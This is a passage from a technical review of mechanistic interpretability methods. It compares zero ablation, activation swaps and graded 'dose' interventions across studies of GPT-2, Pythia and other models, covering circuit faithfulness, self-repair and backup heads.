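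But the algorithm serves only to select the donors. Nobody changes one of its variables and works out what the new output should be. Every prediction is that the behaviour will stay the same, which limits what the test can refute. If a hypothesis describes the real mechanism correctly but also assigns a false role to an idle component, scrubbing that component will leave the output unchanged, as predicted.

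A swap tests a variable whose values represent something specific. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their algorithm first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Only the first pair matches in the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), and only the second matches in the donor input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), so the answer to both is "false".

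Suppose we now swap in the donor's values for the neurons that represent whether the first pair matches. The algorithm has "no match" from the donor for the first pair and "no match" from the base for the second, so it predicts "true". The network, which Geiger and colleagues built by hand to follow the algorithm, also outputs "true".

The swapped variable in this example also has just two values, but unlike those of the ablation variable, both are possible results of a computation, and each leads to its own prediction. In other tasks, the variable could have dozens of values, as with the sum of two numbers in the addition network or the name to avoid in indirect object identification, and each value gives a separate test that the hypothesis could fail.

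This is also why a hypothesis often doesn't specify what zero ablation should do. Under Geiger and colleagues' procedure, the alignment map covers only activations that some input produces. If zero isn't one of them, it corresponds to no value of the algorithm's variable, so the algorithm doesn't determine what the output should be. The five accounts above avoided this problem because they specified the later step as exact multiplication, which is defined at 0. Hypotheses about language models are rarely this complete, so researchers predict only that performance will drop.

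### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims with a hierarchy from Judea Pearl, one of the founders of modern causal inference. They illustrate its three levels with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

1. Observation: do certain activations predict whether the model refuses?
2. Intervention: does replacing those activations change how often it refuses?
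3. Counterfactual: on one particular prompt that got past the model's refusals, would a different activation have led it to refuse?

Evidence from one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level. For example, a classifier that predicts refusal from a model's activations with 92% accuracy would not show that those activations cause the refusal. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as being at a higher level than the method supported. They inferred each claim's level from verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of mistaken findings.

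The hierarchy is too coarse for choosing between ablations and swaps. Joshi and colleagues place zero ablation, activation patching and interchange interventions all at the second level, although the table of five accounts shows that these methods tell different rivals apart. Joshi and colleagues recognise this, and distinguish between using evidence from the wrong level and having an "identification gap", in which evidence from the right level still fits several explanations. Ablation's trouble with the three information carriers is an identification gap.

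### Is a swap a counterfactual?

There are good arguments for placing interchange interventions at either the second or the third level. The word "intervention" suggests the second, but a swap seems to answer a third-level question, namely what the network would have output on this prompt if this component had held something else.

Joshi and colleagues argue for the second level. In Pearl's account, answering a counterfactual takes three steps. Abduction infers the hidden factors that produced what actually happened. Action changes the variable of interest. Prediction works out the new outcome with the hidden factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". In their view, activation patching performs the action step but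 lacks the causal model needed for the other two. They add that an IIA score measures agreement across many pairs of inputs, while a counterfactual concerns one particular run.

The argument for the third level is that abduction is trivial in a deterministic network. It is difficult in medicine, for example, because whether a patient would have recovered without a drug depends on facts about the patient that nobody recorded. A network's weights and prompt fix every activation, and the experimenter has both. Lorenz and Tull define counterfactual queries for models with deterministic mechanisms, in which all randomness comes from external variables. Such a query compares copies of the model that share external values but differ in what the experimenter sets. An ordinary run and a patched run on the same prompt fit this description, with the prompt as the external variable. Chance enters only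 if the model picks its next token at random, and using the same random numbers in both runs removes it.

The second argument is stronger for claims about the network's own activations. The patched run's output is the answer to the Eiffel Tower question, and a further causal model couldn't improve on it. The researcher still has to specify what stays fixed, because an ordinary patch and a path patch can give different answers. Averaging the results over many pairs gives an interventional summary, but each individual result is still counterfactual.

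Joshi and colleagues' caution is more convincing for claims about the algorithm than for claims about activations. "If layer 5 had held this vector" describes what the experimenter did, while "if the network had represented the landmark as the Colosseum" interprets the same run through an alignment map, which might be wrong. The vector could carry other differences between the two prompts, and one of those could have changed the output. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching a transformer amounts to a counterfactual.

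Calling the swaps counterfactuals doesn't affect which hypotheses are identifiable. An enabler and an idle component respond identically to every swap at C, in each run as well as on average, so no swap at C can tell them apart.

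## Do ablation tests on language models leave rival explanations standing?

Researchers can list every rival explanation for the small networks discussed so far, but not for a trained language model. They can still check the conclusion of an ablation test by applying a second kind of test to the same component or circuit. Several did so in 2026, and the second test often changed the conclusion.

### Zeroing and swapping the same layer

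Guo and colleagues ran both interventions on every layer of GPT-2 small while it completed factual statements such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". They counted each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component, 24 in all, and intervened only at the final token, where the model produces its answer. For each of 500 pairs of base and donor, they compared an ordinary run on the base with two altered runs, one that replaced a component's activation with the donor's and one that replaced it with zeros.

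The score Y is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Each intervention then gets an index:

swap index = average of (Y − Y after swapping)² ÷ (2 × variance of Y)

zero index = average of (Y − Y after zeroing)² ÷ (2 × variance of Y)

δ = swap index − zero index

The average squared difference between the scores of two unrelated prompts is twice the variance, so an index of 1 means the intervention moves the score about as far as switching to an unrelated prompt would. Guo and colleagues discard any component with an index above 1, because the intervention has probably pushed the network outside its normal operation.

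The most striking result is for the first MLP layer, whose swap index was 0.181, 2.31 times its zero index (δ = 0.103). In one example, swapping in the layer's activation from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th among the model's predicted next tokens. The swap index ranks the layer first of 24, but standard importance scores rank it much lower. Zero ablation ranks it 9th; direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component's output adds directly to the right answer's logit, ranks it 11th; and AtP*, a gradient-based estimate of patching effects, ranks it 13th.

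Some of this gap may come from the scoring rule rather than the intervention. Guo and colleagues describe their zero-ablation ranking as an average drop in the score, so prompts where the score rises offset prompts where it falls. The swap index squares each change, so rises and falls can't cancel. The zero index also squares the changes, and it too ranks the first MLP layer first. The jump from 9th to 1st is therefore weak evidence that zeroing misses the layer. The ratio of 2.31 is a fairer comparison because both indices use the same prompts and formula.

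They also tested the rankings by keeping only the top few components and zeroing the rest at the final token. The unmodified model chose the right answer over the wrong one 91.2% of the time. With only the swap ranking's top two components, it did so 70.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the zero ranking's top two and 59.5% for an average random pair. With four components the zero ranking was slightly more accurate, and with eight the two rankings were level. The swap ranking preserved more of the logit difference at all three sizes.

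The sign of δ depends on the task. For indirect object identification (IOI), the first MLP layer had a δ of −0.122, so zeroing it did more harm than swapping it. The largest positive values were in attention layers 9 and 10, where the Name Mover heads are. The same layer can supply varying information for one task and a steady signal for another, so an explanation of its role has to specify the task.

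The factual-recall result partly holds in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger and newer model, where the first MLP layer has a swap-to-zero ratio of 5.37. But the first attention layer has the largest swap effect in that model, and its δ is strongly negative. Guo and colleagues count this as the same early-layer channel in another module, although by their own sign rule a negative δ means that the layer's presence matters more than its content.

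### Which information does a layer carry?

A positive δ doesn't show what information the layer carries, so Guo and colleagues controlled what the donor had in common with the base. A factual prompt has a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, and a relation, such as "is owned by". The researchers took 47 subjects that appear with at least three relations in CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, and formed 141 pairs of each kind in the table. The table's entries are swap indices.

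| Component | Subject and relation both differ | Same subject | Same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.081 |
| Attention layer 9 | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.067 |

Most of the effect of swapping the first MLP layer's output disappears when the donor prompt has the same relation as the original prompt, and most of the effect of swapping attention layer 9's output disappears when it has the same subject. So the MLP layer's output depends mainly on the relation, and the attention layer's output depends mainly on the subject. Zero ablation can't be used to show this difference because it has no donor.

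But the MLP result could have a simpler explanation. The first MLP layer may carry the prompt's last word and have no role specific to relations. At the final token, only one attention layer has altered the residual stream before this MLP layer, so the MLP's input contains little information beyond the last word. Prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, such as "by" or "in". Donor prompts with a different relation but the same last word would distinguish the two explanations.

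The swap index also measures only how much the output changed, not what it changed to. If the layer's output determined which relation later layers look up, swapping in "can be found in" should make the model name a place where Yahoo! Tech can be found. Interchange intervention accuracy would test that prediction.

A further experiment shows that later layers process the swapped information. Guo and colleagues repeated the swap in the first MLP layer while holding the outputs of the late attention and MLP layers at their original values. This cancelled 82% of the swap's effect, measured by squared changes in the score. If the swapped activation had travelled straight along the residual stream to the output, holding the late layers fixed would have cancelled none of the effect.

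### What the labels "content" and "substrate" assume

Guo and colleagues call a component with positive δ a content channel and one with negative δ a substrate. They justify the labels with a model that splits an activation into a part that varies between prompts and a part that stays constant, plus small remainders. Let C be the variance that the varying part contributes to the score, and N the square of what the constant part contributes. Then, apart from error terms:

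swap index = C ÷ variance of Y

zero index = (C + N) ÷ (2 × variance of Y)

δ = (C − N) ÷ (2 × variance of Y)

A swap cancels the constant part, because the base and donor share it, and leaves the difference between their varying parts. If those parts are independent, their difference has twice the variance of one of them, and this factor of 2 cancels the 2 in the denominator. Zeroing instead removes the constant part and a single varying part.

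The derivation assumes that the score responds almost linearly to changes in the component, that the varying parts of matched prompts are independent draws that average zero, and that the different parts of the activation are uncorrelated. Nobody can observe the size of the error terms in a real model, so Guo and colleagues present the labels as evidence that depends on these assumptions.

The formulas imply that the swap index divided by the zero index equals 2C ÷ (C + N), which can't exceed 2, but the measured ratios were 2.31 and 5.37. Sampling error might explain the first, but the second suggests the error terms are large for that layer.

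Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with mean ablation in place of zero ablation and again found a positive difference, 0.067 for the first MLP layer. This adds little, because under the same assumptions the difference is positive for any component whose variation affects the score, whether C or N is larger. Mean ablation removes one varying part and keeps the constant part, so its index is C ÷ (2 × variance of Y), which is half the swap index.

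"Content" here therefore means whatever varies between prompts and affects the score. That distinguishes an information carrier from the enabler described earlier, but it doesn't show which of several possible pieces of information the component carries.

### Twelve neurons and their subsets

Yavuz found a sharper disagreement in the capital-city experiment, where 12 neurons mattered under zeroing but not under replacement. To check whether all 12 were needed, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of them. In eight of the ten questions, zeroing either of two subsets with no neurons in common produced at least half of the full effect. So even as a list of neurons whose removal hurts performance, the full group of 12 was not the only candidate.

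The study's second experiment followed up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not change the answer. Yavuz wrote 20 questions with a similar structure, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering "Scar" requires first working out that the main character is Simba, an intermediate answer that Yavuz calls the bridge.

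For each question that a model answered correctly and with enough confidence, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counts as flipped if the model then ranks the bridge above the right answer.

| Model | Questions tested | Answer flips | Flips from either of two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
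| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, but the full group was rarely needed. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

Patching and zeroing also affected the output differently. Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. Zeroing 12 neurons selected for their effect under ablation raised the bridge's logit by 2.7 and lowered the right answer's by 5.4. When asked for the country where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, Qwen answered "Italy" without intervention, began its answer with "Leonardo da Vinci" after patching, and answered "France" after zeroing. An ablation score counts both changed answers as failures, but only the first is the error we would expect if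 the patch had supplied the bridge.

Even the patches didn't work only by supplying the bridge. Yavuz also patched the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question. This removed a median of 85% to 92% of the margin, depending on the model, compared with 152% to 189% for the intended patch. Roughly half of the intended patch's effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer, which a donor with the wrong bridge also did.

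Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low. Of the 28 questions whose answer flipped, 15 had a starting margin below 4, and 13 of those had two separate subsets that each sufficed, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results and calls the finding exploratory.

Arithmetic may explain much of this pattern. If the neurons' effects add up, two separate subsets can each flip the answer only when the whole group moves the margin by more than twice its starting value. That is easier when the starting margin is small, even if the underlying computation is the same. The number of "sufficient" subsets therefore depends on how close the answer was to flipping, so the pattern doesn't show that confident models have a unique mechanism. Yavuz recommends reporting the starting margin for this reason.

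### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Whole circuits can have alternatives too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all from the Pythia family, whose training data is public. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target.

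They drew the words from four bands based on how often each word occurs in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They then ran ACDC, the program that removes connections one at a time, on three fresh samples for each condition. Five models, five conditions and three samples gave 75 circuits.

Comparing only the connections might suggest that each band has its own mechanism. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared an average of only 37% of the connections that appeared in either. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable.

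To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions had in common and added those found for only one band. If the added connections were specific to that band, they should have raised accuracy much more on it than on the others. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band (on a scale from 0 to 1) and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

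Most of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs on the same band, yet each circuit worked just as well on the other runs' test data. The set of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions was more stable. In every model above 70 million parameters, this set closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit.

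A test that could not detect any difference would give the same result, so the researchers built a control. They trained small transformers on a task where one cue word means the model should copy from the prompt and another means it should answer from a memorised table. In six of these transformers, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those six, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The transfer figure was −6%, compared with 81% to 97% between frequency bands.

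They also ran swaps, replacing the residual stream at the final position with the stream from a donor prompt in another band. In the four larger models, this produced the donor's target at least 94% of the time, as often as a donor from the same band did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure comes from the layer where swapping worked best, which in three of the five models was the last one. By then the stream already holds the answer, so swapping it transfers the answer however the model computed it. The result shows that the bands encode a finished answer in the same way, but it doesn't show that the model reaches that answer by the same steps.

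### Rivals, or one mechanism described twice?

Two of these circuits can both be sufficient for the task, but they are rivals if each is claimed to be exactly the set of connections the model uses to do it. That claim can't be true of both, and the repeated runs give no reason to believe it of either.

The circuits seem to describe the same algorithm. Their common core contains most of the heads associated with a well-known two-step copying procedure, in which some heads mark each token with the one before it and others use those marks to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. In the largest model, the core includes all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of the second step. Researchers who proposed this algorithm from different circuits would make the same predictions about the output.

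A circuit could transfer well even if the model had more than one route. If a model had two complete copying routes, as in the OR network, a circuit containing either one would work for every frequency band. The control experiment doesn't test this case, because its two routes do different jobs. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results support noisy searches and multiple minimal circuits but don't establish whether the model has several independent pathways.

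Another of their results rules out the extreme case, in which a second complete route exists outside the circuit. Such a route would have preserved the behaviour when they removed the circuit and kept everything else, but accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and stayed below 0.5% for the rest. The alternatives must therefore lie in the connections around a shared core that the model needs. Ablating several of these alternatives together would show how independent they are.

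Conversely, two circuits with the same heads may differ in mechanism, and no measure of head overlap would reveal the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, which found that the same IOI head can carry different internal signals for different prompt templates while keeping its general role.

### The kind of ablation changes the score

The faithfulness of the Pythia circuits also depended heavily on the kind of ablation, the problem Miller and colleagues reported in 2024. Under resample ablation, the circuits from the four larger models averaged between 88% and 96% accuracy on their own band. Under mean ablation, the averages for all five models ranged from 14% to 68%. Under zero ablation, accuracy fell almost to chance in the three largest models.

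One reason is that ACDC used resample ablation to choose the connections. It kept those needed when the rest of the network receives activations from another prompt, and these may not be the ones needed when the rest outputs zeros. A high faithfulness score can therefore result partly from using matching ablations in the search and the test.

The choice of ablation method can also affect which explanation looks right. Under resample ablation, the connections specific to a band helped that band slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the ablation method, because it vanished under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, these connections improved accuracy by at most 0.004 under zero ablation, which is too little for a difference to show. Under mean ablation, the difference in the same three models was 0.048 to 0.069,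 larger than under resample ablation but too noisy to be statistically significant. The connections may therefore still be slightly specialised.

The result of an ablation test also depends on what counts as "outside the circuit". A strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected. A looser and more common test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. In the largest Pythia model, switching from the strict test to the looser one raised the common core's accuracy by 0.85. The faithfulness score of the 26-head IOI circuit comes from the looser kind of test, because that circuit is a list of heads, not individual connections.

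In a converse to the 2024 finding, the 2026 work shows that several circuits can get the same score on the same test. Exhaustive searches had already shown this for toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which Yavuz cites, reports a similar result for large language models, including a very sparse circuit in which no single connection is indispensable.

### Damage from any disturbance of the same size

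The least interesting alternative to any account of a component's role is that any disturbance of that size at that point would have harmed the network's performance. Ablation changes the residual stream, and some parts of a network may be sensitive to changes regardless of what information is lost.

Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They tested image classifiers, so their figures don't carry over to language models, but the method would work there too. For each block, they computed the change that mean ablation makes to the stream, shuffled the numbers in that change among the stream's dimensions, and added the shuffled version instead. This kept the disturbance's size and location but removed its relation to what the block had computed. If the real ablation does more harm than the shuffled one, the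 extra harm depends on content.

In the smallest of three MambaVision models, which combine attention with another way of mixing information between positions, the two kinds of damage had nearly equal effects on accuracy. Averaged over the model's 12 blocks, the difference was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. Location mattered much more, as disturbances of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another. An ablation study would have ranked the first of these blocks as far more important, although the ranking mostly reflects how fragile the network is at that point.

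The result was different in DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, where real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. In its first layer, however, the shuffled ablation lowered accuracy more, by 10.1 points compared with 1.4 for the real one. A shuffled ablation can itself be unnatural, since it may put large values in dimensions that normally hold small ones. Ablating a block also lowers accuracy less in MambaVision, by 0.34 points on average in the smallest model compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small, so there was less room for a large difference between real and shuffled ablations.

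Resample ablation, which uses a real activation from another input, doesn't remove the problem. Kousar and Zia note that it disturbs the stream about √2 times as much as mean ablation, because it replaces one input's deviation from the average with another's. Squaring √2 gives the factor of two in Guo and colleagues' formulas. Some of the extra harm from a swap is therefore expected from the size of the disturbance alone.

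The language-model studies contain partial versions of this control. Guo and colleagues replaced the donor's activation with random noise. At the first MLP layer, the noise had a swap index of 0.101, compared with 0.181 for matched donors, and at attention layer 9 it had 0.033, compared with 0.044. Noise therefore reproduced more than half of the effect at the first layer and about three-quarters at the second. Donors from the IOI task, which is unrelated to factual recall, scored 0.196 at the first MLP layer, slightly above the matched donors. The effect was smaller when the prompt and donor shared a relation. General fragility doesn't easily explain that reduction, so the comparison is better evidence of content than the swap index itself. Random neurons are a poorer control for generic damage because Yavuz matched them to the selected neurons by layer, not by how much the intervention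 changed the stream.

Generic damage is a weaker explanation when whole groups of blocks are removed. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, although the losses from removing them one at a time add up to only about 3. Shuffled disturbances in all six blocks, with the alignment between blocks preserved, lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The blocks together therefore carry content that removing a single block barely reveals, perhaps because the remaining blocks compensate for its loss.

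## Does a network repair itself after ablation, or only appear to?

When an experimenter ablates a component of a language model, later components often compensate by changing their outputs, which raises the right answer's score again. Researchers call this self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) gives an example from the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. The three Name Mover heads directly add 2.52 to the logit difference, yet removing all three lowers it only from 2.57 to 2.29.

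One explanation is that later components stay idle while the Name Movers work and take over when the Name Movers are ablated. The other is that the later components were already opposing the Name Movers' signal and simply stop when ablation removes it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* defends the second explanation and calls such a component a counterweight. Both explanations predict that ablation will make the later components contribute more to the right answer, but they differ on what those components were doing beforehand.

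### Where the idea of backups came from

Wang and colleagues saw the effect in their original study of the IOI circuit. When they ablated the Name Movers, other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, started to contribute. The Negative Name Movers, which normally lower the score of the name they attend to, did so less strongly.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study in 2024, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* recounts. They attributed self-repair partly to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before components read it, and partly to a few late neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is ablated. They concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Some of the early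 evidence therefore already pointed to the second explanation, although the word "backup" suggests the first.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in neuroscience. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, which makes the region look more essential than it is. Self-repair has the opposite effect in an ablation study, because it makes a component look less important. The parallel is limited because a bird recovers over time, while a language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation experiment, so any repair has to happen within a single run.

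### Why no constant can separate the two explanations

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses a task in which a model classifies statements as true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs in one fact. Suppose a component C has different values on the two statements in a pair, and a later component R reads C.

To measure R's contribution, the experimenter replaces R's activation with its value on the partner statement and records how far the margin for the right verdict falls. A positive contribution means that R supports the verdict, and a negative one means that R opposes it. If R depends linearly on C, its contribution is proportional to

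R(x) − R(partner) = g × [C(x) − C(partner)] + [other inputs on x − other inputs on partner]

where g is the strength of the link from C to R. Now ablate C:

1. Set C to a constant v on both statements.
2. The first bracket becomes v − v = 0, whatever v is.
3. R's contribution now comes only from the second bracket, which doesn't contain v.

The ablation study therefore produces two numbers, R's contribution before and after C is ablated. R's contribution rises if the ablation deleted a negative first term, but it also rises if R switched on because C failed, so the two numbers can't distinguish these explanations. Ablating with zero, a mean or some other constant doesn't help, because they all give the same second number. A random donor, chosen regardless of whether it is true or false, has the same effect on average.

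An experimenter could avoid this cancellation by looking only at true statements, measuring R's raw output, and moving the constant towards C's value on false statements. This would make the intervention a swap for the true statements.

### Swapping the signal by degrees

The paper's alternative is a swap of adjustable strength, which it calls a dose and writes as λ. At λ = 1, C keeps its normal value. At λ = 0, it sits midway between its values on the two statements, and at λ = −1 it takes the partner's value. The partner statement gets the mirror image, so the first bracket becomes λ times its normal size. This gives

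contribution of R = own + γλ

Here "own" is what R gets from other routes, and γ is what C's normal signal adds through R. A counterweight has a negative γ. A component with a positive γ passes the signal on, and the paper calls it a relay.

In the table's invented example, R contributes −1 in the intact network and 0 after ablation. The last two columns show two versions of the damage explanation.

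| Dose λ | Standing counterweight | Switches on when the signal is nearly gone, then stays on | Switches on only while the signal is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 (full swap) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The three accounts agree at the two doses an ablation study compares and differ at every other dose. A full swap reverses the counterweight's contribution, which no constant can do.

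A component might also respond to damage in exact proportion, starting with the slightest loss. Its behavior would then match the counterweight column, and the two explanations would be the same rule in different words. The explanations therefore differ in what they predict for small changes near the intact state, which affect a counterweight but not a component that responds only after a failure.

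### What the dose experiments found

The paper reports these swaps on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, the one or two neurons that served as C carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The later components were mostly neurons, selected from the weights alone because their outputs make words like "true" and "wrong" more or less likely.

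Of 81 such components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One neuron in Gemma contributed −2.1 logits in the intact model, summed over true and false statements, and about +1.1 after a full swap. The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how the researchers chose the components, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

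The researchers fitted a straight line to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. Its predictions missed by a median of 9% of each component's range. A gentle curve through the same three points had about one-sixth of the line's squared error. The results count against a sharp switch in these components, but they don't establish that the response is exactly linear. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

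The weights provide a second kind of evidence. Components whose input weights align more with C's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Since ablation doesn't change the weights, this supports the idea of a standing connection. But the alignment correlates about as strongly with a component's contribution in the intact model, and it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

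Rescaling by layer normalisation explains little of these changes. For the strongest counterweight in each of three models, it could account for at most 4.5% of the rise. That check covers only swaps, and the paper acknowledges that deleting a component can shrink the residual stream and so amplify everything else. Gong and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by removing the Name Movers and holding the scale fixed. The documented backups kept about 81% of their increase in importance, so rescaling doesn't explain most of it.

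### The dispute in the IOI circuit

The same dose experiment on GPT-2 small is directly relevant to the original backups. The researchers swapped two of the Name Movers, both in layer 9, between prompts with the two names exchanged. This swap can affect the ten heads of the published circuit that lie in later layers. Seven of them followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

Head 7 in layer 10 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times the next steepest. This head is a Negative Name Mover, and earlier work had already found that it suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. The heads labelled as backups had slopes between −0.127 and −0.004.

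Two of those backups had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The tenth head, the other Negative Name Mover, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 7 in layer 10, through which it seems to receive much of the signal. This route is a reasonable explanation for the curve, although the researchers found it after seeing that the head didn't fit.

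Gong and colleagues have figures that fit this picture, though they don't discuss counterweights. They measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference, before and after removing all three Name Movers:

| Heads | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

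About half of the compensation comes from heads outside the backup list. Before the ablation, those heads together opposed the right answer, and they include both Negative Name Movers, so a natural explanation for much of their change is that they opposed it less afterward. The backups, as a group, already supported the right answer. They can still count as counterweights under the formula, which only requires a negative γ, but "opposition" then means that they contribute less while the Name Movers contribute more.

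### What freezing the backups measures

Gong and colleagues set out to find backups, not to explain why they respond. Their method, conditional co-ablation, scores each head by

growth = (effect of ablating the head after removing the Name Movers) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

The score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution score computed on the intact model. A score based on which heads are active together with the Name Movers in the intact model reached 93%. The researchers then removed other trios of heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, and the documented backups ranked above other heads only about 40% of the time. The backups therefore react specifically to the loss of the Name Movers rather than to damage in general.

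To test whether the backup heads cause the repair, the researchers removed the Name Movers and froze the eight documented backups at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth scores, four of which were documented backups, lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across four sets of prompts.

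This is good evidence that changes in these heads' outputs preserve the answer, but it favours neither explanation. Freezing a head removes the change that the ablation causes in its contribution. For the component in the dose table, that change is 0 − (−1) = 1, whether the component switched on or stopped acting as a counterweight. The growth score has the same limitation because it also compares only the intact and ablated networks.

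Another of their experiments does bear on the dispute. They removed the Name Movers gradually, scaling down their outputs in four equal steps:

| Share of Name Mover output removed | Size of backups' output, relative to intact | Further loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

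The backups respond about as much to the first quarter of the damage as to the last quarter. A component that switched on only after a failure would not respond this way, so the result favours a connection that is always present. The evidence is modest because the table averages over eight heads, and heads that switch on at different thresholds could produce a similar average.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be undetectable in the intact model. In their constructed network, the main path has strength q, which is 1 when the path is present and 0 when it is removed, and the backup contributes 1 − q. The backup therefore contributes nothing in the intact network, and ablating it has no effect, just as if it were irrelevant. This is consistent with the counterweight account because 1 − q is linear, so removing half of the main path would make the backup contribute half. A component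 can contribute nothing and still have a standing connection to the component it backs up.

### What would refute the counterweight account

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair has a single explanation, which goes further than its experiments. They cover one true-or-false task, read at one answer token in four models, and one circuit in GPT-2 small. The paper extends the account to other settings only as a conjecture:

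- why automated circuit searches give different results with different kinds of ablation
- why a model partly recovers its refusals after researchers ablate a direction that controls them
- why steering a model with a truth probe can push it the wrong way
- why a model can relearn knowledge that training was meant to remove

The conjecture is that ablation in these cases also releases counterweights, and the paper has no experiments on any of them.

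The paper says the account would be refuted in a given setting if a component with almost no connection to the ablated one in the intact model became active after the ablation. It calls this genuine gating and doesn't rule it out in other settings.

Gong and colleagues use head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the Name Movers. It is also one of the two backups whose slope in the dose experiment was indistinguishable from zero (−0.012, standard error 0.007). Together, these results resemble the refuting case, a head that does not respond to the Name Movers' signal but does respond to their removal, so this head is worth checking.

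More ordinary explanations are possible. Gong and colleagues measured what the head writes directly to the output, while the dose experiment measured its total effect, which later heads can partly cancel. Zeroing the Name Movers also removes the constant part of their output, which a swap between names leaves in place, and the head may respond to that part. The dose experiment's result also depends on the reference chosen for the measurement. With the reference used for the four larger models, all ten heads had reliable slopes. Measuring this head's contribution in the same way when the Name Movers are deleted and when they are swapped by degrees would show whether the head is an exception.

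## In which cases did swaps decide between named algorithms?

The dose experiments compared two explanations of how one component responds to another. Researchers have also used swaps to test which of several algorithms a language model runs. These algorithms give the same answers on ordinary prompts, so the researchers looked for swaps that would make their answers differ. This worked, at least in part, for a price-checking task, for the IOI circuit and for questions about who likes what. In a dispute about small networks that multiply permutations, the evidence did not come from swaps.

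### Does Alpaca check a price against two limits?

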